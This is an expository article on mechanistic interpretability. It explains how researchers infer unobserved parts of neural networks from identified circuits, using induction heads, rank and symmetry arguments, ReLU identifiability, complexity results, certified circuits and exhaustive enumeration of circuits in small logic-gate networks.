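# Inferring unobserved structure of neural networks from identified circuits

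## What a circuit is, and what people infer from one

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining its internal workings. They typically identify a circuit, a small part of the network that, according to the people who found it, carries out one behaviour, such as continuing a phrase that has already appeared in a text. Large language models contain billions of internal numbers, and researchers have explained only a small part of any model, but they still draw conclusions about the rest. For example, they find one piece of a mechanism and infer that another must exist to supply its input, or they explain a model's behaviour on one kind of sentence and expect the explanation to hold for other sentences or for the next model. These conclusions need premises beyond the observations, and published work does not always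 state those premises.

### The parts of a transformer

A network's weights are the numbers set during training and fixed afterward. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each input. Anyone with a copy of the model can inspect all its weights without running it, but activations exist only for inputs on which someone has run the model.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the model then converts the last token's vector into a score for each possible next token.

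Within each layer, attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. A head computes a query from the vector at the current position and a key from the vector at each position up to that point. The better a key matches the query, the more the head attends to that position, meaning the more weight it gives it. The head then copies a transformed version of the information at those positions into the current one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that where a head attends and what it copies depend on separate sets of weights, so researchers can analyse the two separately. The layer's other component, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger set of values, called neurons, passes each through a nonlinear function and compresses the result back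 to the original size.

Layers communicate through the residual stream, a running total with one vector per position. Each component takes its input from this total and adds its output back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as a plain sum:

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 stands for the original token vectors, and Attn_k and MLP_k for what the attention heads and the MLP block of layer k add. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that is close to linear for any fixed input.) A component "reads" the directions in the stream that its input weights pick out, and "writes" along directions that its output weights determine. What it writes stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it. Multiplying the output weights of one component by the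 input weights of a later one therefore shows how strongly the later one reads from the earlier, even if they are dozens of layers apart.

### From the network to a circuit

A network's computational graph has a node for every component and an edge wherever one component reads what another has written. A circuit is a subgraph which a researcher believes carries out a particular behaviour. Barez and colleagues also allow features as nodes, meaning structures in the activations that correspond to a concept, because architectural parts make awkward units. Single neurons and single heads often respond to several unrelated things, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) concludes that networks do not divide naturally along architectural lines. The choice of nodes is therefore itself a guess about how the network works.

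Most of the evidence for a circuit comes from intervening on components. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, with an average or with a value from another input, and measures what the model loses. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, liken it to a knockout experiment, in which biologists disable a gene to learn what it does. Activation patching copies a component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Suppose a model correctly continues a passage that repeats itself, and the researcher also runs it on a version without the repetition. If copying one head's activation from the altered run into the original run spoils the prediction, that head was carrying information about the repetition. As a number:

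effect of S = M(normal run) − M(run with the activations of S replaced)

S is the component or set of components being tested, and M is a measure of performance, such as the right token's score minus a wrong token's. Automatic search procedures run this test, or a quick approximation of it, on every edge of the graph.

Researchers judge a circuit by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the whole network's behaviour on the task. To measure it, researchers leave the circuit running and replace everything outside it with activations from an altered input. A circuit is complete if it contains everything in the network that can produce the behaviour, including backups, and minimal if it contains nothing superfluous. The definitions vary. Many researchers call a circuit faithful only if removing it also destroys the behaviour, as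 Barez and colleagues note in their survey. The survey measures completeness as the share of the behaviour that the identified components account for. It reports that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour, and that few circuits are at once sparse, necessary and sufficient.

These standards can conflict. If a network has two heads, P and Q, that can each do a job alone, a circuit containing only P is faithful and minimal but incomplete. Adding Q makes it complete, but then removing either head alone has no effect, so both fail a naive test for minimality. A better test is whether each head matters once the other has been removed. The same redundancy makes ablating P in the full network misleading, because Q takes over, the output hardly changes, and P appears to do nothing.

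### Explaining a part, or outlining the whole

Finding a circuit is only one way to make a network simple enough to understand. An online essay, *Subsets and quotients in interpretability*, contrasts it with describing the whole network roughly, as a handful of modules that interact simply but whose insides remain unexplained. The essay calls the first approach a subset and the second a quotient, after the mathematical terms. A subset keeps only some elements of a collection, while a quotient covers all of them but merges those that count as equivalent. The essay compares this to the difference between reading the first chapter of a book, which gives that chapter's exact text but leaves the others unknown, and reading a summary, which gives a rough idea of every chapter without the exact wording. Its examples of subsets include the work on how GPT-2 small, an early language model, identifies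 the indirect object of a sentence. Its examples of quotients include attempts to sort a network's neurons into clusters. The two approaches coincide when the part being explained covers nearly the whole network, as in a small network that does only modular addition and whose algorithm researchers have worked out.

A circuit is like the chapter. On its own it barely constrains the rest of the network, so a claim about the rest needs an added premise. A rough description of the whole does constrain the rest, though loosely, and a reader's comment beneath the essay points out that such a description also has a domain of validity, outside which it may fail. The essay argues for using both. A reliable description of the whole can supply the missing premise. For example, if there is good reason to think that a group of heads forms a module for some task, identifying a few of them narrows down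 what the others do.

### Four targets, four premises

People draw four kinds of inference from a circuit. The most limited concerns missing parts of the same circuit, as when somebody finds a head that needs a certain input and infers which component provides it. The second concerns the rest of the network, and the claim is usually that the other parts don't affect the behaviour. The third concerns the same network on other inputs, including out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind absent from the training data or from the data used to find the circuit. Sharkey and colleagues include this kind of inference in their definition of understanding, which is the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical end. The fourth concerns other networks. Olsson and colleagues went from two-layer models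 without MLP blocks, where they could trace a mechanism through the weights, to models of up to 13 billion parameters, where they say their evidence was mainly correlational.

All of these share a form:

observed part + linking assumption → prediction about an unobserved part

If the networks consistent with the observations differ in their unobserved part, we cannot predict that part from the observations alone. A linking assumption rules out some of these networks. The inference is sound if the assumption is true of the network in question and the remaining networks agree about the unobserved part. If only most of them agree, the inference gives a probability. A prediction can therefore fail because the assumption was false, because it was true but ruled out too few networks, or because the original circuit was wrong.

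Uniqueness is the assumption that only one mechanism fits the evidence. If it holds, the mechanism is identifiable, and finding most of it determines the rest. Redundancy can make this assumption false, as with P and Q above. Barez and colleagues give a real example. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but this does not show that the model represents refusal only in that way.

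Modularity is the assumption that the network divides into parts that work largely independently, so that damage to one spares the others. Negative claims, such as the claim that one part does not affect another, depend on it. Elhage and colleagues give architectural reasons both to expect modularity and to doubt it. A head works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, within a residual stream that has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so two heads can easily write to separate subspaces and never interact. But halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions of the stream by about a hundred to one, so their signals have to overlap. This is superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions. The same work also illustrates how fragile negative claims can be. Its original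 diagram of a two-layer model showed second-layer heads reading significantly from just one first-layer head, and the text remarked that most heads took no part in such interactions. The team later found a bug in the library used to make the diagram, and the corrected version showed more interaction, including another first-layer head on which two of the second-layer heads relied.

Structural correlation is a statistical or exact dependence between parts of a network, so that knowing one part gives information about another. It is weaker than uniqueness, since knowing one part may only make some possibilities for the other more likely. For example, if one component passes information to another through the residual stream, the second component's weights must read from the directions that the first component's weights write to.

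Universality is the hypothesis that separately trained networks develop the same features and circuits. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which networks converge on the same algorithms, from a strong form, in which their internal representations also converge, and judge the strong form less well supported. Olsson and colleagues observe that work on attention heads often assumes universality without arguing for it. They quote an analogy from earlier research on image models, that if every species had a completely unrelated anatomy, biologists would have little reason to study more than humans and a few domestic animals.

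The premises do not match the targets one to one. For example, a claim about new inputs usually depends on both uniqueness, so that no dormant second mechanism takes over, and modularity, so that parts of the network that were idle on the old inputs do not interfere.

### A worked case: the induction head

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. In the token sequence A B C A B, the head at the second B attends to C, the token that followed the first B, and raises the score of C as the next token. Olsson and colleagues identify such heads by testing attention heads on repeated strings of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

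To do this, the head uses its query at the second B to search for a position that came right after a B. It must select the position of C, whose key is computed only from the residual stream at that position. The original vector there encodes C but not the preceding B, so some earlier component must have added the information that the previous token was B. MLP blocks process each position separately, so that component must be an attention head in an earlier layer. Someone who finds the induction head can therefore predict that the model has a previous-token component upstream, which marks each position with the token before it, without having looked for that component. Elhage and colleagues found exactly this arrangement in their two-layer model. They called the general pattern, in which an earlier head's output shapes a later head's keys, K-composition. The need for an earlier head also explains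 why ordinary one-layer models have no induction heads.

The inference from an induction head to a particular earlier head assumes that only one algorithm is possible, and the architecture nearly guarantees this. Elhage and colleagues mention a second algorithm, available when the residual stream also contains information about each token's position. An earlier head can then find the previous occurrence of the current token and copy its position forward, and the induction head attends to the position after that one. This algorithm still needs an earlier attention head, but one with a different job. Olsson and colleagues built a model in which even the presence of an earlier head can't be inferred. They changed the architecture so that each token's key was mixed with the previous token's, in proportions set by training. This supplies the shift that the earlier head would normally provide,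 so an induction head can work without one. The inference therefore depends on the architecture.

Direct measurements of the upstream part exist for small models. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a replication in two-layer attention-only transformers. His group replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the performance lost by ablating the head was recovered. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99 per cent. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to the first token and to exact matches) recovered about 65 per cent, and allowing for matches two tokens long added another 10. The previous-token head, which is the inferred component, fitted its description better than the observed induction head did. The group already knew what to look for,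 so the result confirms the roles of the two heads but is not a blind test of the inference.

The replication also gives an example of structural correlation. The previous-token head copies token information into a new subspace of the residual stream, and the induction head's weights translate it back. Someone who knew only the induction head's weights could compute which directions the unseen component should write to, then search the earlier layers for a head that writes to them.

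The argument does not establish which head does the job, whether several heads share it, or what else those heads do. In the corrected analysis of the two-layer model, two of the induction heads also depended on a head that attends to the last several tokens, which no one would have deduced from the minimal mechanism. Previous-token heads are reportedly widespread in language models, but the deduction does not depend on that observation.

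### Rules for the step from observation to mechanism

The induction case is unusually clear because its premise follows from the design of the transformer. In most cases, researchers have no agreed way to decide whether an inference of this kind is legitimate. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes this its main criticism, arguing that the field has good instruments and some partial guidelines but no general logic for getting from measurements to claims about mechanism. The paper proposes a starting rule and five principles. The rule is that every finding depends on how it was measured; results of activation patching, for example, can change with how the researcher alters the input. The five principles concern whether the chosen unit (neuron, head, feature, circuit) is the right one for the phenomenon, whether the network uses the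 information that a component represents, what role a component plays beyond the fact that it matters, how the roles depend on each other, and what stays the same when conditions change.

Two examples from neuroscience show why a single silencing experiment may not be enough to infer what a brain region does. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one song region disrupts singing at once, but permanently damaging it causes only a passing deficit, so the first result alone would overstate the region's role. In mice planning a movement, researchers silenced part of the motor cortex in one hemisphere, and the activity there was disrupted but recovered rapidly. When they silenced both hemispheres, the activity did not recover by the end of the delay period before the movement. Comparing the two results reveals a hidden backup, in which each hemisphere can restore the other, because the second experiment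 was designed to separate explanations that the first could not.

Hu and colleagues argue from past cases and don't measure whether studies that follow their principles reach more reliable conclusions. Most of the gaps they describe also concern the observed part of a network, such as what a patching result shows about the patched component. Their last principle is the most relevant to unobserved structure. They cite findings that the algorithm a circuit implements stays relatively stable across training, tasks and model sizes while the components that implement it change. If that is right, the prediction that some earlier component marks each position with the previous token should transfer well, but a prediction about which head does it should not.

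## Mathematical results: when a part determines the rest

For some kinds of structure, theorems give the exact conditions under which one part of a network determines another. Let O stand for the observed part, U for the unobserved part and L for the linking assumption. As before, O and L justify a prediction about U only if every network compatible with both has the same U.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, take the same idea from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. They group hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish into equivalence classes, and call a quantity identifiable if it is the same throughout each class and differs between classes. The evidence picks out a class but not a member within it, so it can support a coarse claim without supporting a more detailed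 one. For example, finding an induction head shows that an earlier attention head exists, but not which of two possible jobs that head does.

Stronger assumptions allow more predictions but are more likely to be false. Observations can sometimes reveal a false assumption, because L must be false if no network satisfies both O and L.

### Modularity and correlation do opposite work

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and write w_ij for the weight from input j to output i. A researcher knows that w11 = 2, w12 = 6 and w21 = 1, but not w22. Without an assumption, w22 could be any number. Suppose, however, that the matrix has rank one, which means that its rows are all multiples of a single row. The second row is then half the first, and the missing weight must be 3:

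w22 = w12 × w21 / w11 = 6 × 1 / 2 = 3

The rank assumption is a case of structural correlation. It lets three of the four weights determine the fourth. It is also testable, because measuring w22 and finding 5 would show that the matrix doesn't have rank one.

Now suppose instead that the layer consists of two independent modules, so that w12 and w21 are both zero. Knowing that w11 = 2 now leaves w22 completely open. The same holds for larger matrices, where B1 and B2 are blocks of weights:

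W = [ B1 0 ; 0 B2 ]

Any B2 is compatible with any B1, so the first module does not determine what the second contains. The modularity assumption implies only that the connections between the blocks are zero. This makes modularity useful for explanation, because a researcher can work out everything the first module does without looking at the second. Correlation between parts of a network, by contrast, lets a researcher infer the unexamined part from the examined one.

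The two assumptions can conflict. If the matrix has rank one, w12 = w21 = 0 and w11 = 2, then w22 must be zero, so two working modules cannot share a rank-one matrix. In general, the ranks of independent blocks add up, so in a matrix with many independent modules the observed weights determine less about the others. The assumptions can also hold together, as when both modules are copies of one template. Then B2 equals B1, and finding one module reveals the other even though neither affects the other's output.

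How much does a low rank save? Arrange an n-by-n matrix of rank r so that its top-left r-by-r corner K is invertible (its rows are independent of one another). Call the block to the right of the corner R, and the block below it S. The remaining block then follows from these three:

missing block = S × K⁻¹ × R

The three known blocks hold r² + 2r(n − r) = r(2n − r) numbers. For n = 1,000 and r = 10, that is 19,900 numbers out of 1,000,000, or about 2 per cent. Some matrices in transformers have low rank by design. An attention head that works in 64 dimensions within a 768-dimensional residual stream copies information through a 768-by-768 matrix of rank at most 64, so 94,208 numbers determine all 589,824 entries.

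The observed entries must be in the right places as well as numerous enough. If a researcher spent all 19,900 observations on the first twenty rows of the large matrix, the other 980 rows would remain undetermined. Each row and each column needs at least r observed entries. The observed entries must also contain the relevant pattern. If w11 and w21 are zero and w12 = 6, the matrix has rank one whatever w22 is. Likewise, if a matrix has only one non-zero entry, the only way to find that entry is to observe it. Small errors can also grow. With w11 = 0.1, w12 = 6 and w21 = 1, the formula gives 60 for w22, but a researcher who misread w11 as 0.2 would get 30. The matrix must also have the assumed rank, or be close enough to it that the errors stay small. A later section reports measurements of whether trained weights are this regular.

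Symmetry is a second source of exact dependence. Suppose a layer treats every position in a circular sequence alike, so that shifting the input by one place shifts the output by one place. With three positions, a first row of (a, b, c) forces the second row to be (c, a, b) and the third to be (b, c, a). One row of n numbers then fixes all n² weights. Convolutional networks have a similar property by design because they apply the same filter at every location in an image. A transformer also applies the same weights at every token position, so a head's weights at one position determine its weights at all the others. If a symmetry is learned and not built in, it may not hold exactly and needs to be checked.

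### Recovering a network from its behaviour

Another kind of symmetry makes inference harder because it allows different weights to produce the same function. In a fully connected network of ReLU neurons, each of which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, reordering the neurons in a layer along with their connections doesn't change the output. Doubling all of a neuron's incoming weights and its bias (a constant added to its input) while halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the output either. Someone who sees only inputs and outputs can therefore recover at most an equivalence class of weights, which is the goal of *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021).

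Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, showed that this much recovery is often possible. A ReLU network is piecewise linear: its input space divides into regions, and the output is a linear function within each. At the boundaries between regions, some neuron switches on or off. A first-layer neuron's boundary is a hyperplane (a straight line if there are two inputs), and its equation gives the neuron's incoming weights, up to scale and sign. A later neuron's boundary bends where it crosses the boundary of an earlier one, because the earlier neuron starts or stops contributing there. The size of the bend gives the weight between the two neurons.

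The algorithm finds the boundaries by querying the network along line segments and looking for places where the slope of the output changes. It then tests which boundaries are flat all the way across, assigns those to the first layer, and works upwards from there. The proof of recovery, up to reordering and rescaling, requires that neighbouring regions compute different linear functions and that the boundaries of any two connected neurons cross somewhere. It also excludes a set of exceptional networks that has probability zero.

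In experiments, the algorithm recovered with high accuracy the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. The networks were small. Some were trained on handwritten digits and others to memorise 1,000 random points. The algorithm sometimes failed to identify a small fraction of the second-layer weights.

Some of these gaps are unavoidable. If an earlier neuron is never active when a later one is, a small change to the weight between them has no effect on the output, so no experiment on inputs and outputs can measure that weight. Rolnick and Körding point out that such networks occur with nonzero probability.

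*Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (Phuong and Lampert, 2020) proves that for every architecture with one output and layers that never get wider from input to output, there is at least one network whose function determines its weights up to reordering and rescaling. The comparison is among networks of the same architecture and leaves out degenerate cases. The paper is often cited for uniqueness, and its abstract might suggest a stronger result, but the theorem does not show that every such network has this property. The proof constructs a network in which every first-layer boundary has a long chain of later boundaries bending at it, which reveals its layer. In other networks the boundaries cross too rarely, and several different assignments of neurons to layers could produce the same boundaries. *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) adds that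 the amount of redundancy varies across the space of possible weights, so a result about one setting of the weights need not hold for the setting that training produced.

All of these results also assume far more evidence than a circuit study has. Rolnick and Körding's algorithm can query any input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data. Perfect agreement between two networks on a restricted range of inputs proves little about how they compare outside it. For example, the functions ReLU(x) and ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 5) agree on every input up to 5 and differ on every input above it, because the second has an extra neuron that is inactive up to 5. Interpretability researchers who can read the weights would see that neuron, but they would still have to notice that it matters.

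### Partial recordings and a wiring diagram

Neuroscientists often face the reverse situation, with a wiring diagram (a map of which neurons connect to which) but recordings from only some of the neurons. Whether these determine what the unrecorded neurons do is another application of the criterion. Suppose that a recorded neuron adds up the outputs of two unrecorded ones, and that the diagram gives both connections a strength of 1. Each unrecorded neuron multiplies its input, which the researcher knows, by a gain, which the researcher does not know:

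v = g1 × s1 + g2 × s2

Here v is the recorded neuron's activity, s1 and s2 are the inputs, and g1 and g2 are the gains. At one moment the inputs are 1 and 2 and v is 8, and at another they are 3 and 1 and v is 9. Only g1 = 2 and g2 = 3 fit both moments, so the outputs of the two unrecorded neurons were 2 and 6 at the first moment and 6 and 3 at the second.

This stops working if s2 is always twice s1. Each recording then yields the same equation, g1 + 2 × g2 = 8 after rescaling, and infinitely many pairs of gains satisfy it. It also stops working if the connection strengths are unknown. The recordings would then fix only the product of each gain and its connection strength, so a low-gain neuron with a strong connection would look the same as a high-gain neuron with a weak one. The wiring therefore has to be known accurately, and the inputs have to vary enough to distinguish the hidden neurons'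 effects. Real neurons are also nonlinear and connect in loops, which makes the equations harder to solve.

Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, tested how much a wiring diagram contributes, using a simulated larval zebrafish whose true circuit they knew. A language model wrote and refined programs to predict the activity of 36 neural units while the fish watched moving patterns. The researchers built and tested the models on three patterns and held back a fourth. The best unconstrained program predicted activity on the first three patterns better than standard forecasting methods, but it failed on the fourth, and its effective connections did not match the real ones. When the researchers supplied the search with a wiring diagram showing which connections existed, it recovered connection signs and strengths close to the true values,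 and the resulting model also generalised to the fourth pattern.

When the researchers set the sensory input to zero, even the true circuit predicted activity worse than a baseline that used the average of past activity. Ranking models by prediction error without that input would therefore have led them to reject the correct one. The experiment supports the claim that a wiring diagram can rule out wrong mechanisms, but it does not test the prediction of unrecorded neurons, because the researchers recorded all 36 units. It also used an error-free diagram, which nobody has obtained for a real brain. A trained network's weights, by contrast, are an exact diagram that includes the strength of every connection.

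### What observation, intervention and counterfactuals can support

The unconstrained zebrafish models predicted well with the wrong connections, which can happen whenever the only evidence is observational. Suppose two components of a language model are active on exactly the same inputs. The second may take its input from the first, or both may take theirs from some earlier component. The activations are identical either way, so more recordings on inputs of the same kind will not distinguish the two cases. Ablating the first component will, because the second then changes only if it depends on the first.

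The computer scientist Judea Pearl organised this difference into a three-level hierarchy, which *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) calls association, intervention and counterfactuals. Association concerns which things tend to occur together, intervention concerns what happens if someone changes something, and counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for almost all causal models, observations do not determine the answers at the two higher levels. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies a finite, deterministic instance of this problem and measures how far one must go beyond the observations to resolve it.

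Joshi and colleagues apply the hierarchy to interpretability, with a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: activations in a layer predict whether the model refuses | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention: changing those activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) |
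| Counterfactual: on one prompt where the model complied, a particular change would have produced a refusal | The change would have caused a refusal on that run | The same change works on other prompts |

Circuit discovery usually produces evidence of the second kind, for example that ablating a circuit changes the model's behaviour on the tested prompts. Joshi and colleagues argue that people often read this as a claim of the third kind, that the circuit is the key mediator of the behaviour, without showing that no other circuit would do as well.

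Networks have an advantage over most subjects of causal research. A doctor can't give a patient a drug and also see what would have happened to the same patient without it, but a researcher can run the same prompt again with one activation changed. One more run therefore gives the counterfactual answer for any single prompt and change. The difficulty is inferring the answers for all the prompts and changes that nobody has run. What researchers can identify depends on which experiments they perform. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up will never distinguish them, but a magnet will.

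### When an answer exists but is too hard to compute

A network's weights determine the answer to any precise question about its circuits, but finding that answer may take too long. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed how the time needed grows with network size, for networks made of MLP layers with single neurons as components. One problem they studied is to find a circuit of at most a given number of neurons that reproduces the network's output on one given input. This problem is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is easy to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. The problem stays hard when the network has few layers. Finding a circuit whose size is provably close to the smallest is also intractable, under all five notions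 of approximation they considered.

If the circuit must reproduce the network's output on every possible input, the problem becomes harder (Σ₂ᵖ-complete). Checking a single proposed circuit also becomes difficult, because it requires ruling out a disagreement on any input. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this gap in difficulty partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set turn out to be unfaithful on other inputs.

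Counting how many circuits suffice for a behaviour is intractable, even when the behaviour is the output on a single input. In the worst case, this makes the most direct check that a circuit is the only one infeasible for large networks. Testing redundancy is also hard in general, but it becomes feasible when the researcher suspects only a small group of neurons. For a group of 20, one can check whether the output survives the removal of every possible subset by trying all of them, about a million in total.

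An algorithm can always quickly find a quasi-minimal circuit, which meets a weaker requirement than minimality: it reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks that behaviour. An empty circuit fails to reproduce the behaviour and the whole network succeeds, so if neurons are added in a fixed order, adding one of them must turn failure into success. A binary search finds such a neuron in few steps, but the other neurons in the resulting circuit may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues argue that existing automated searches, which run quickly, are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits and unlikely to find truly minimal ones.

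These are worst-case results, so they don't show that any particular trained network is hard to analyse. Adolfi and colleagues accept that training might produce structure that makes the search easy, though they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Their results concern neurons in MLPs. Transformers contain MLP blocks, so the difficulty carries over to searching for circuits of neurons in a transformer, but searching over a few hundred attention heads is a much smaller problem.

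### Circuits with proofs attached

Two papers from 2026 prove guarantees for the circuits that automated methods find. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify how closely a circuit matches its network over a continuous region, not only at sampled points. Their first guarantee is that, with the rest of the network fixed at constant values, the circuit's output must stay within a set tolerance of the full network's for every input in small regions around the samples. Their second guarantee covers patching, where the input stays fixed and the activations outside the circuit may take any values they would take on inputs from a chosen region. To prove these guarantees, they join the network to a copy of its circuit and pass the pair to a verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's outputs.

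The certificates made a large difference in tests on small image classifiers. On a network for handwritten digits, the usual sampling method found circuits of about 13 neurons, but only 19 per cent of them matched the network throughout the region. The certified search found circuits of about 16 neurons, all of which matched. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, 47 per cent of the sampled circuits matched. The certified search was much slower, taking about 610 seconds per circuit for the digits, compared with a third of a second for sampling, and about 50 minutes for CIFAR-10. Current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models, and the certified regions are small neighbourhoods of known images, so the guarantee does not extend to new kinds of input.

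Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four degrees of minimality and illustrate them with a toy network of six components. The network combines its components by exclusive or (XOR), an operation that gives zero when a value is combined with itself. Component v1 carries the input x2, v2 and v3 both carry the input x1, v4 and v5 both carry x1 XOR x2, and v6 is always zero. The network's output is x2.

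- The circuit {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} is quasi-minimal, because removing v1 breaks it.
- The circuit {v1, v2, v3} is locally minimal. Removing any one component breaks it, but removing v2 and v3 together does not.
- The circuit {v2, v4} is subset-minimal, so no smaller selection from it works.
- The circuit {v1} is cardinally minimal, the smallest that exists.

The example also shows that a minimal circuit need not be unique. The pairs {v2, v4}, {v2, v5}, {v3, v4} and {v3, v5} and the single component v1 are all subset-minimal, and all compute the output exactly. A researcher who found {v2, v4} could prove that it was faithful and minimal and would still have no grounds for predicting what v1 does. The next section describes how researchers have enumerated such alternatives in trained toy networks.

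Greedy search, which deletes components one at a time while the circuit still works, can get stuck at a local minimum like {v1, v2, v3}. It reaches a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Faithfulness is not monotonic in the toy network, because {v1} is faithful and {v1, v2} is not. Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds when a circuit has both of their guarantees, the patching region includes the input region, and any mixture of activations from that region also counts as possible.

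Hadad and colleagues call a group of components a blocking set if removing it breaks every circuit for the behaviour. Under monotonicity, the smallest blocking set is the smallest group that contains at least one component from each circuit. If heads P and Q can each produce the behaviour alone, that set is {P, Q}. Removing a behaviour for certain requires a blocking set, and finding one circuit is not enough to identify one.

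Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address a different weakness, which is that changing a few of the examples used to define a behaviour can change the circuit that a search returns. They delete each example at random with a fixed probability, run the search on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component that appears in more than a threshold share of the runs counts as certified in, one that is absent from more than that share counts as certified out, and the method abstains on the others and leaves them out of the circuit. The number of changes to the example set that the certificate covers is

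r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

where τ is the threshold, p is the probability of deletion and the brackets mean rounding down. With their usual settings for images, τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, r is 1. The reasoning is easy to follow for a single replaced example. In 60 per cent of the runs the random deletion removes that example, and the search sees exactly the same data as before. The replacement can therefore shift a component's share by at most 40 points, from above 95 per cent to above 55, so the component keeps its majority. With larger example sets Anani and colleagues certified up to 59 changes. The stated confidence is 99.9 per cent, because the method estimates the shares from a finite number of runs.

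The certificate covers only the choice of examples. It doesn't show that the circuit is complete or that the search procedure has the right target. If a search consistently misses a backup component, the method will certify that component as outside the circuit. But the method scales further than verification, and Anani and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 small. On the task of identifying the indirect object of a sentence, their certified circuit kept 13 per cent of the network's edges, compared with 30 per cent for the uncertified method, and both had perfect accuracy.

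The largest gains that Anani and colleagues report need a more cautious reading. On a set of deliberately difficult photographs, certified circuits from one image classifier identified the right class 94 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for uncertified circuits and 7 per cent for the full network. Circuits that are right so much more often than the network do not reproduce its behaviour faithfully on those photographs. Each circuit was also tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that gave that class as its answer to every image would have scored 100 per cent.

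## Small networks whose answer can be checked

In a network with only a few dozen connections, a computer can test every possible circuit and list all the ones that reproduce the behaviour. Someone who finds one of these circuits and infers something about the rest of the network can then check the inference against the list.

### Every circuit for a logic gate

An MLP with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output has 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 connections. These have 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible subsets, few enough to try one by one. Adding one neuron to each hidden layer raises the number of subsets to about 268 million. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained small networks of this type on logic functions such as XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. They then enumerated the candidate explanations and asked whether the usual criteria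 in interpretability research rule out all but one.

The researchers tried two strategies. The first was to look for a circuit that reproduces the network's output, and then for a sequence of logic gates that the circuit could be carrying out. The second was to start from a candidate algorithm and look for activations that represent its intermediate values. To test a match, the researchers set one of the algorithm's variables to the value it would have on another input, made the same change to the matching activations, and counted how often the algorithm and the network then gave the same output.

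Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues found several circuits with no error, several readings of the same circuit, and several algorithms that passed the causal test in the same network. Larger networks, longer training, added noise and training on several tasks at once did not remove the problem.

A hand-built example shows how this can happen. Four ReLU neurons receive the inputs x1 and x2:

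| x1, x2 | h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) | h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | h3 = ReLU(x1 − x2) | h4 = ReLU(x2 − x1) | ½h1 − h2 + ½h3 + ½h4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network outputs 1 if the last column exceeds 0.4. Of the 16 ways to keep some neurons and set the others to zero, six give the right answer on all four inputs. Two of the six are minimal, and they share no neurons. The pair {h1, h2} checks that at least one input is 1 but not both, while {h3, h4} checks whether the first input is 1 without the second or the second without the first. Setting both h1 and h2 to zero changes no answer, so it would be wrong to conclude from finding {h1, h2} that the behaviour depends on that pair.

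Even the pair {h1, h2} can be interpreted in more than one way, because treating a neuron as a logic gate requires choosing which activations count as 0 and which as 1. If high activations count as 1, h1 is an OR gate and h2 is an AND gate. If low activations count as 1, h1 is a NOR gate and h2 is a NAND gate. The choice can be made separately for each neuron, and all four combinations give a consistent formula for XOR. These formulas differ only by harmless relabelling, unlike the two pairs of neurons.

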